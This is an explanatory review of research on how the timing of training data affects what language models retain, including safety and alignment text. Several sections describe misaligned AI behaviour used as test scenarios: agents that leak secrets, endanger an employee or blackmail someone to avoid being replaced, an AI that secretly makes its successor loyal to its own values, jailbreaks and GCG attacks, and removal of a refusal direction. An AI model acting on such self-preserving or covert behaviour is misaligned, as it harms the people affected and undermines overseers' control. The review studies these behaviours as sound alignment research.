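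Every model trained on all of the music exactly once. Feng and colleagues put 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of it in pretraining and left the rest for post-training. They repeated the test with 30, 150 and 300 million tokens of music.

Right after post-training, the models trained on music only in that phase were the best at predicting new music, and loss rose as more of the music was moved to pretraining. Fine-tuning on chemistry then reversed the ranking. At all three dataset sizes, the more music a model had processed in pretraining, the lower its final loss on music. If models simply forgot their oldest data most, the result would have been the opposite.

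According to the paper's summary, it is best to split the music between pretraining and fine-tuning. But the loss used to measure retention kept improving as more music moved to pretraining, so a split is best only for a developer who cares about both the score after post-training and how much the model retains later.

Every model trained on the same amount of music, so the amount can't explain these results. They are good evidence that a model's abilities depend on when it sees each part of a dataset, not only on what the dataset contains. But moving the music also changed other training conditions. In pretraining, the music was mixed with web text, while in post-training it was undiluted and came with a new learning-rate schedule. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences led models to retain what they learned from the early music.

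### Equal scores that hide a difference

In a companion experiment, Feng and colleagues again varied how much of the music dataset went into pretraining, from none to all of it. But they then trained every model on the full dataset in post-training, repeating it until the loss on new music stopped improving. All the models finished post-training with nearly the same loss.

The models began to differ during fine-tuning on chemistry, when those with more music in pretraining retained more of what they had learned about music. Those models also had up to one extra pass over the music, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. However, the one-pass test suggests that the extra pass isn't the main reason they retained more.

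A developer who tested these models only after post-training would have considered them equivalent. Their scores at that point measured how well they predicted music, but gave almost no information about how easily further training would undo that ability. This matters to anyone who releases a model for others to fine-tune or plans another round of training. It may also apply to safety behavior, which later fine-tuning can weaken too.

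One way to check is to fine-tune a copy of the model on something unrelated and repeat the test. A short trial may be enough. In models with 1 billion weights, Feng and colleagues could already see after 6 percent of the fine-tuning which training recipes led to more retention, and the ranking did not change after that.

Yang and Park's city models also had similar losses after pretraining and very different results after fine-tuning. That difference came from random choices, which developers can't easily use, but they can plan early exposure.

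Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, report a similar difference at a larger scale, which became clear only after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens each. For two of the models, a fifth of those tokens came from a large, varied collection of questions with worked-out answers. One model's collection also included 1.2 million carefully selected examples. The two models averaged 64.09 and 64.07 after pretraining. After the same fine-tuning on the selected examples, the model already pretrained on them scored 50.95 and the other scored 46.70.

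This is weaker evidence than the music experiment. The tests after fine-tuning were different and mostly harder. After pretraining, the models had equal averages, but the one with the selected examples was about 3 points worse at mathematics and about 3 points better at code, so other tests might have revealed part of the gap before fine-tuning.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether more fine-tuning could make up for a lack of reasoning examples in pretraining. Doubling the fine-tuning data for a model pretrained without such examples raised its score from 26.62 to 34.01, but the weakest model pretrained with them scored 37.33 after ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning can't replace early training on reasoning. However, the models saw very unequal total amounts of reasoning data. A fifth of the trillion pretraining tokens is 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, which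 is likely far more than the 4.8 million examples in ordinary fine-tuning contain.

### Features that later training leaves alone

To explain why early data might last, Feng and colleagues analyze a simplified network with two layers. The strength of each feature in this network is the product of two weights, u and v. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to that strength, a gradient step changes the weights by

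Δu = −η g v  and  Δv = −η g u

If both weights are zero, neither changes, however useful the feature would be. A feature that is missing after pretraining therefore stays missing.

Such a network learns its strongest features first. A feature that only music uses has no strength in web text, so a network pretrained only on web text never learns it. If music makes up a share α of the mixture and the feature has strength β in music, its strength in the mixture is αβ. With α = 0.03 and β = 50, that is 1.5, which may be enough for the network to learn the feature, so a small amount of music could make a lasting difference.

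If pretraining includes no music data, the network can improve at music only by changing features that it also uses for other text, and fine-tuning on chemistry then changes those features again. A network that saw music during pretraining can use specialized features that chemistry text doesn't activate. The gradient on chemistry is zero for these features, so fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change them.

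The mathematical result depends on strong assumptions. One is that mixed pretraining produces the specialized features instead of the shared ones on which the tasks disagree. If the network learned both, post-training would also change the shared features, and fine-tuning would undo those changes. The analysis of post-training also assumes that missing features are exactly zero, while in a real network they would probably be weak. The evidence from language models consists of losses, which can't show directly whether specialized features exist.

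The retention results are fairly general. Early exposure helped in all four data combinations tested at 135 million weights, including two that used instructions instead of music for post-training. At 1 billion weights, it helped again with music. In one test with instructions, it didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining the instruction data and learning the next task, but it did with a newer and more varied instruction dataset.

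Feng and colleagues also looked for signs of the same effect in OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became on 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples. It forgot less on familiar examples, meaning those the base model had already predicted well. Among examples on which the instruction-trained model had done equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This fits the idea that early learning lasts, but the researchers couldn't control what OLMo 2 had trained on. Familiar examples may also be forgotten less because they are closer to ordinary text.

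### Replaying general text during fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model can't control its pretraining, but they can mix general text into their fine-tuning data. Developers usually do this to prevent forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also make a model better at the new task, even though a smaller share of the data is about that task.

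Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million weights on a total of 4 billion tokens. The specialized data was only 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code, which they repeated many times. When they added general text to the last phase, they removed the same amount from pretraining. They express the benefit of this replay as data efficiency, where a value of 2 means that training without replay would need twice as much specialized data to reach the same loss.

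| Specialized data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Best schedule, with some specialized data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

In the fine-tuning runs, each phase had its own learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer's running averages were reset at the start of the second phase. In the midtraining runs, a single schedule covered both phases. The last two columns use midtraining without replay as their baseline.

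The midtraining comparisons come close to testing order alone, because they kept the total amounts of general and specialized text the same. For instructions, the best order helped as much as increasing the specialized data from 4 million to 19 million tokens. Effects this large may occur only when data is very scarce.

The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay. Without replay, switching from separate schedules to the single one improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.77 for instructions, 6.37 for mathematics and 9.92 for code. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release checkpoints from before the final decay, along with the optimizer state.

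Replay and early exposure are partial substitutes. When three quarters of the code was already in pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. DatologyAI found replay less effective than early exposure. Its music model with specialized pretraining and no replay did better than an ordinary model whose fine-tuning data included 10 percent general text.

Kotha and Liang also tested replay on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. One model learned to operate websites from human demonstrations. Its accuracy was 32.86 percent without replay, and adding general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5 percent. Another learned Basque from 200 million tokens, and replay improved its accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2 percent. In both tests, the replayed data was added to the specialized data, so the models with replay also trained for longer.

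Kotha and Liang suggest explanations for the benefit of replay that don't involve specialized features. They observed that the loss jumps at the start of fine-tuning, and think replay may make the change of data less abrupt or give the model more steps to recover. They also suspect that replay reduces overfitting. In a simple statistical model with 400 parameters, fitting fewer than 400 new examples mostly captured their random errors, and mixing in old examples greatly reduced the problem. In the language models, stronger weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting, wasn't a substitute for replay.

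Replay can also make fine-tuning faster. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes tiny models (6 million weights) that learned English and then Spanish. Without replay, a high learning rate in the second phase made them forget much more English. Replay prevented most of that forgetting, so the models could be trained at a high rate and reach the same loss on Spanish much sooner.

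## Safety and alignment text placed early or late in pretraining

Early exposure helped models retain what they had learned about music, and it might also help them retain safe behavior, which developers usually teach in post-training. Several research groups have therefore added safety text to pretraining and varied when it appears.

### Four starting points for safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of educational web text, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They took the safety data from an earlier paper, *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which a language model had rewritten harmful passages to keep the facts but explain the dangers. The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons. Harmful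 text also contained a warning tag, inserted with a 5 percent chance at each token position, so that the model learned to expect the tag in harmful contexts.

A method called SafeBeam uses the warning tag to filter answers during generation. In ordinary decoding, the model draws each token from the ten most probable. SafeBeam instead develops ten candidate answers at once and drops the half in which the model assigns the highest probability to the warning tag coming next.

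Models began training on the safety data immediately, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Without the safety data, they trained only on text rated as safe. The model that never got the safety data is therefore comparable to one trained on filtered text, not on the ordinary web.

Sam and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. They tested the base models, then the same models after instruction tuning that included some refusals, and again after a pass of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure". The table shows which starting point gave the safest model in each test.

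| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

No starting point was best in every case. The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, where starting early helped under both kinds of decoding. After instruction tuning alone, no model complied with more than about 6 percent of the harmful requests, so timing could make little difference.

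The starting point also determined how much safety data a model got. A model that started on the safety mixture 0 percent of the way through pretraining trained on it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that started at 20 percent trained on it for 480 billion and one that started at 60 percent for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't hold these amounts fixed.

This matters most for the SafeBeam and classifier results. SafeBeam depends on how well a model predicts the warning tag, and the models that started earliest had the most practice at it. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' internal activity, and the classifiers worked best on models that had started early, especially when the data included tags.

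Under ordinary decoding, the amount of safety data can't fully explain the differences in safety, because the models with the most of it weren't the safest before the mathematics training. Starting with safe text alone may have helped. But Sam and colleagues estimated uncertainty by sampling five answers per prompt, which doesn't measure how much a second pretraining run would differ from the first. A gap between the 0 and 20 percent starts could therefore be variation between runs.

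Introducing safety text early in pretraining didn't make the models refuse harmless requests more often under ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, it led to slightly more refusals, but the answers the models did give were more helpful.

### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Safety text can also describe how AI systems behave, without any requests or refusals. The web contains many stories and articles about dangerous AI, and a model trained on them might come to predict that an AI assistant will act that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

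The researchers wrote 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offer two choices. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. They generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions, in forms ranging from news articles to film summaries. One set of documents describes AI systems that make the good choice in similar situations, and the other describes systems that make the bad one. They held back the remaining 1,503 questions to test whether the effect carried over to situations without matching documents.

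The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. On questions with matching documents, the ordinary base model made the misaligned choice 45 percent of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51 percent, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent. Filtering out most text about AI, without adding any, lowered it to 31 percent. On questions without matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 percent, while those about badly behaved AI made no difference.

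The two-choice format makes some of these numbers hard to interpret. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50 percent. The 45 percent baseline and the 51 percent score may therefore be partly due to the models having no clear preference, but the drop to 9 percent can't be explained that way. Even so, choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size couldn't have done.

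### Moving the documents to the end

Tice and colleagues then tested whether the documents had to be there from the beginning. In one version, the documents appeared only in midtraining. In another, they came in a final phase of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. The paper calls this phase the last 1 percent of training, but it is closer to 0.2 percent. Every model then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million demonstrations followed by preference tuning.

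| Documents | Placement | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good AI | Final phase | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
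| Bad AI | Final phase | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, later documents had a larger effect in both directions, even though there were far fewer of them. This fits the evidence that a finished model best retains text from late in its training. The learning rate didn't weaken the late text's effect here, because it rose to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ at the start of midtraining and again at the start of the final phase.

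Post-training changed the ranking for the good documents. Misaligned choices rose by 4 percentage points in the model that saw the documents throughout, by 14 points in the one that saw them in the final phase, and by 18 points in the one that saw them only in midtraining. Tice and colleagues think the rates rose because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AI systems seeking power or deceiving people.

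The smaller rise in the first model resembles the music results. But this model was trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the other, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their timing from that of their number. Both models also got the same kind of documents in midtraining, so the comparison shows the effect of adding 5 billion tokens of earlier documents to the late ones, not of changing when the same documents appear.

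The gap between 13.2 and 15.2 percent is also small. Both figures are averages over eight phrasings of the questions, and the rates vary enough between phrasings that the difference could easily be due to chance. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9.3 and 9.4 percent. In a parallel set of models trained on web text without most of its discussion of AI, adding the documents in a final phase worked better than including them throughout, at 11.9 against 15.6 percent. A developer with a finished base model can apparently get most of the benefit by adding a short final phase, which is much cheaper than pretraining again.

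The midtraining and final-phase models had the same amount of synthetic text, so the number of documents can't explain why the final phase worked better. But the documents made up half of the text in the final phase, compared with 1 percent in midtraining, and the final phase had its own new learning-rate cycle, which lasted about 240 steps. Any of these differences could be responsible.

Strangely, the model that had the bad documents throughout made the misaligned choice less often after post-training than the model without synthetic documents (26.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behavior may be easier to train away from it, and cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) in support. But this wouldn't explain why the bad documents did lasting harm when they came late. The model also became much less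 misaligned during the first 8 billion or so tokens of midtraining, although the share of bad documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no clear reason for the drop.

The odd result could also be due to chance. The baseline and the models with late documents share one pretraining run, while each model with documents throughout comes from its own run, with a different shuffle. Tice and colleagues had enough computing power for only one run of each kind, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each. Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs can produce models that refuse different requests after the same safety training, so the odd result may not reappear in a second run.

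The documents slightly reduced general ability, as these scores after post-training show.

| Test | No synthetic documents | Good AI throughout | Good AI in midtraining | Good AI in final phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
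| IFEval (following instructions) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (facts) | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

Including the documents throughout pretraining lowered scores by 4 points on average, and including them late lowered scores by 2. The losses are uneven, and Tice and colleagues point out that reshuffling the training data may account for some of them.

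After post-training, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' rates of misaligned choices hardly changed, so the differences in alignment persisted. But when the researchers trained four of the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four showed emergent misalignment, including the one trained on good documents throughout.

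### The same reflections, early or late

A better test of timing would change only the order of the data, with identical post-training, a constant learning rate and several runs per placement. In Tice's set-up, moving all 5.5 billion synthetic tokens into midtraining would make them about a tenth of that phase. Spreading the 500 million late tokens over the whole run would be easier, and they would make up about 0.1 percent of it.

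Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, met several of these conditions. They wrote a constitution (a list of values for an AI assistant) and had a language model comment on 51 million web documents from the point of view of an assistant with those values. Half of the text had been flagged as harmful, and the rest was a random sample of harmless text. The comments, which they call reflections, average 53 tokens, and each sits at a random point in its document.

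The larger models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained from the first step on documents with their reflections included. Another trained on the same documents without the reflections, then repeated them in midtraining with the reflections added. This second pass computed the loss only on the reflections, using the documents as context. The same tokens therefore contributed to both models' loss, and both models trained on the same 300,000 conversations in post-training.

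Early reflections had a larger effect on the models' values than late ones. Minder and colleagues gave the models two-choice dilemmas about AI risk that the training data hadn't targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone has faked the results of a trial for a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report it. The model with early reflections made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones, which did no better than a model without reflections. The model with early reflections also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution.

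The timing of the reflections had little effect on the models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both early and late reflections made the models more resistant, and the late ones worked at least as well. A third model, which had the reflections both early and in midtraining, did well on all three kinds of test, but it trained on every reflection twice.

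Minder and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. For these models, the advantage of early reflections was only about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the harder constitution questions. They conclude that the benefit of starting early grows with scale, but two sizes with one run each are weak evidence for a trend.

This experiment is the best evidence so far that the timing of alignment text matters when its amount is fixed, but the early and late models also differed in other ways. The late reflections were more concentrated and came while the learning rate was falling. The annotated documents also appeared twice in the late model's training data, and switching off the loss on them may itself have weakened the effect of the late reflections. In a separate test with the smaller model, early reflections barely improved answers about the constitution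 when training ignored the loss on harmful documents. The late model differs from that case because it had already learned from the documents once, but the test suggests that the surrounding text matters as well as the reflections.

The benefit also depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues had written the post-training answers in the same voice as the reflections. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, the early model lost its advantage on the dilemmas. As in the music experiments, the effect of the early data appeared only after some kinds of later training.

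### Whether early safety data resists later training

Sam and colleagues found that models with early safety data were harder to misuse after training on mathematics. Minder and colleagues ran a similar test with 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse on values, but the one with early reflections kept its lead. They also all lost most of their resistance to harmful requests. On one standard set, the share of successful attacks rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and early reflections gave no clear protection.

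The amount of safety data could explain why the two results differ. In Sam's experiment, models that started on the safety mixture earlier also saw up to two and a half times as much of it, while Minder and colleagues kept the amount equal. Sam's safety data also included explicit refusals, and training on chemistry may disturb refusals more than training on school mathematics does. Replaying safety data worked better than changing when it first appeared. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data brought the attack success rate back to about 2 percent for every model.

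Refusing harmful requests and choosing between values also seem to be partly separate abilities. Minder and colleagues removed a direction linked to refusal from the models' internal activity. This broke every model's refusals, but the models trained with early reflections still gave the most aligned answers to questions about values. So there may be no single best time to introduce safety data, because different kinds of safe behavior respond differently to timing.

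### Learning two behaviors one after the other

With small networks, researchers can repeat such experiments many times and look for a mechanism. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples that came before the string. In the balanced curriculum, both tasks were equally common throughout. In the imbalanced one, copying the last symbol made up 90 percent of the examples at first and 50 percent by the end.

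All 100 networks trained with the imbalanced curriculum learned both tasks. Only 22 of the 100 trained with the balanced one did, while the rest mostly memorized their training examples. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task. Those from the balanced curriculum began to refuse the other task too, at least early in fine-tuning, but those from the imbalanced curriculum rarely did.

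This seems to be because networks that learned the tasks one after the other used partly separate circuits for them. When Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention, which moves information between positions, these networks answered only 2 percent of the copy-first questions correctly, but still 99 percent of the copy-last ones. In the balanced networks, accuracy on both tasks fell to around half. Refusal training built on the existing circuits, so refusal spread more easily between tasks that shared a circuit.

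This gives a possible reason for introducing harmful and harmless material at different times, as Sam and colleagues did when they started with safe text alone. But the amounts differ here too, since copying the last symbol made up an average of 70 percent of the imbalanced curriculum over the run and 50 percent of the balanced one. Bruijns and colleagues got equivalent results when they began with the other task, so extra practice on copying in particular isn't responsible. They also found that networks followed the rules of an artificial language more reliably if rule-following sentences dominated early in training. Learning either task is very different from a language model learning what counts as harm.

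### How easily a few examples override late documents

Adding alignment documents late in training is convenient, but a small amount of contrary fine-tuning may be enough to cancel their effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) further trained existing base models on documents about a fictional AI that assigns ships to trade routes. The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion weights. The AI follows a charter of fair rules in one version of the documents and maximizes profit in the other.

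After 190 million tokens about the charter and some general instruction tuning, the model was fine-tuned on 8,192 examples of assigning ships. In every example, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the assignment followed profit instead of the charter. With that change, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

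In conversation, however, the model still answered questions about the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues did not test documents placed early in pretraining, so their result can't show whether those would have held up better. The obvious next experiment is to spread the charter documents throughout pretraining and then add the same 164 examples. This would be expensive because midtraining had no effect on behavior in their 4-billion-weight model, and the smallest model in which it worked had 12 billion weights.

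## Documents about values read before fine-tuning

The ship-assignment experiment by Baines and colleagues tested a method that Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had introduced four months earlier in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec, or constitution, is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave. Developers usually teach it through alignment fine-tuning, which trains the model on conversations where an assistant follows the spec. Li and Wichers, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program with researchers at Anthropic, added a phase between pretraining and this fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing the behavior the spec describes and the reasons for it.

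A set of good answers is usually compatible with several motives, and a model trained on them may learn the wrong one. The bracket networks had a similar problem, because either of two rules fit all their training strings. The documents are supposed to help the model learn which motive the answers express.

### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec based these tastes on a general preference for affordable and accessible things, and the other on a preference for things associated with American culture. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed the cheese preferences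 and fit either reason.

Li and colleagues tested the models on other subjects. They measured the preference for affordability by offering choices between items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and measured pro-American values by asking about economic and cultural policy. Each model leaned towards the value in its own spec, on average over four training seeds.

The documents might have had this effect on their own, so Li and colleagues also tested models trained on the documents and general instruction data but not on the cheese transcripts. These models expressed the values less strongly, which suggests that the cheese transcripts strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to them.

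### The same experiment on six models

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models to see how general this is. They separated the direct effect of the documents from their effect on what the model learns from the cheese transcripts. If T is how often a model expresses the value, the second effect is

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model chooses the affordable item 50 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 52 percent with only the cheese training, 58 percent with only the documents and 70 percent with both. The result is 70 − 52 − 58 + 50, or 10 percentage points. If the two effects were additive, it would be zero.

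| Model | Affordability (95% interval) | Pro-American values (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
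| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, one of them barely, and none lies below. But the model with the largest effect for one value showed no clear effect for the other. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They used one seed per model and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so part of the inconsistency may come from their replication.

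A positive number also doesn't mean that the cheese transcripts made a model express the value more often. OLMo models trained on the pro-American documents were less pro-American with the cheese transcripts than without them. The result was still 0.092, so the transcripts must have lowered the score of the model without the documents even more, by at least 9 points.

### Agents that learn they may be replaced

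Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model managing a company's email discovers from the messages that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, quite unlike the email test.

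The table shows how often two Alibaba models took a harmful action. The figures in parentheses are from Baines and colleagues, who retested the released models.

| Additional training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

The documents had a large, well-replicated benefit for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, fine-tuning alone removed most of the harmful behavior, and the documents lowered its rate by only 3 points in the second test.

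More fine-tuning could partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of harmful actions. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. These ratios count only the fine-tuning examples, not the documents. With 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3's rate of harmful actions fell close to zero without any documents. Li and colleagues ran this comparison with only one seed.

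Baines and colleagues also replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with answers that went against the spec. When they replaced 2 percent, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31 percent of the time with the documents and 65 percent without them. At 20 percent, its rate with the documents was back to 67 percent, the same as with no additional training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80 percent of the answers went against the spec. So the documents gave some protection, whereas in the ship-assignment experiment 2 percent of contrary examples had almost completely reversed the model's choices.

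### Rules, reasons and examples

Li and colleagues used the same test to compare three specs that shared five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third split the rules into more detailed ones until it was as long as the second. The amounts of document and fine-tuning data were the same for all three.

Reasons and detailed rules both reduced harmful actions compared with the plain rules. They also made the models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule as a justification for harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with the plain rules, 12 percent with detailed rules and 2 percent with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

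According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, specific guidance also worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human. The documents had to explicitly present the behavior as a result of the value; mentioning both in the same training data wasn't enough.

Explanations may still need examples to be effective. Baines and colleagues' documents about the shipping charter normally included worked cases in which the AI applied the rules. A model with 12 billion weights that trained on these documents followed the charter in 65 percent of conflicts with the profit motive, compared with 22 percent for a model trained without them. When the documents only described the rules, the figure was 37 percent.

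The documents also did not reliably teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. They raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with two such rules from 19 to 53 percent, but a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26 to 37 percent. Both models followed the rules in the fine-tuning examples almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

### Gemini 3 Flash

Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind applied the method to a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026). They wrote a description of desirable traits and generated forum threads, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has those traits. For the later chat fine-tuning, they had a stronger Gemini model write answers with the relevant traits in its instructions, then removed those instructions before training.

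They tested the models in four situations unlike the training data. In the first, a simulated therapy client pressed the model to confirm delusions. In the second, another model tried for five turns to provoke it into violating one of the traits. The third gave it strong incentives to break a constraint, and the fourth threatened its autonomy.

Chat fine-tuning improved results on all four tests, by amounts the researchers describe as mild to significant. The documents improved most of them, often adding to the gain from chat fine-tuning. General abilities stayed about the same. The later chat data was thus the more dependable of the two in this pipeline. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an earlier post from the same Google DeepMind team, similarly attributes most of Gemini's safety behavior to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than to reinforcement learning.

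The documents did have a clear advantage in teaching the model to name the traits. But early versions of the model that could name the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation. Baines and colleagues saw the same gap when their model endorsed the charter but assigned ships for profit.

McDougall and colleagues also spent many weeks on document training that failed or seriously damaged the model's abilities. They suspect, but didn't separately test, that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because documents added after chat training can make a model forget how to hold a conversation or use tools.

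### Reinforcement learning after the documents

The documents' effect may not survive the reinforcement learning that commercial models go through. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and later results conflict.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about well-behaved AI. In a test that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. They report that such improvements persisted through reinforcement learning. They also trained another model on chat data in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, and only 3 million tokens brought its rate of harmful actions close to zero.

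OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports mostly negative results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and another copy on documents about badly behaved AI. Both then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. The two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, but showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations and agent tasks.

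OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so no later examples showed the model acting on the values in the documents. Li's method depends on such examples, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also points in this direction. Its documents about compassion for animals worked better than question-and-answer pairs with similar content, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. (The comparison was uneven from the start, with 5.12 million relevant tokens in the documents and about 0.19 million in the answers.)

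Relevant examples may not be enough if the later training is reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model on ship assignments where the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable, rewarding correct choices instead of showing it the answers. Without written reasoning, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter only about 8 points more often than the control. With written reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose the most profitable option.

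### Whether the documents have to come first

The cheese experiment trained models on different documents and then on the same cheese transcripts. It shows that the last dataset doesn't determine by itself how a model generalizes. But it doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the models' complete datasets also differ. One includes documents about affordability and the other documents about America. The result is therefore compatible with the view that the whole dataset determines behavior. An exact Bayesian learner would show the same effect in either order, because the documents would make one explanation of the cheese preferences more probable, and the transcripts, which fit both explanations equally well, wouldn't change the odds between them.

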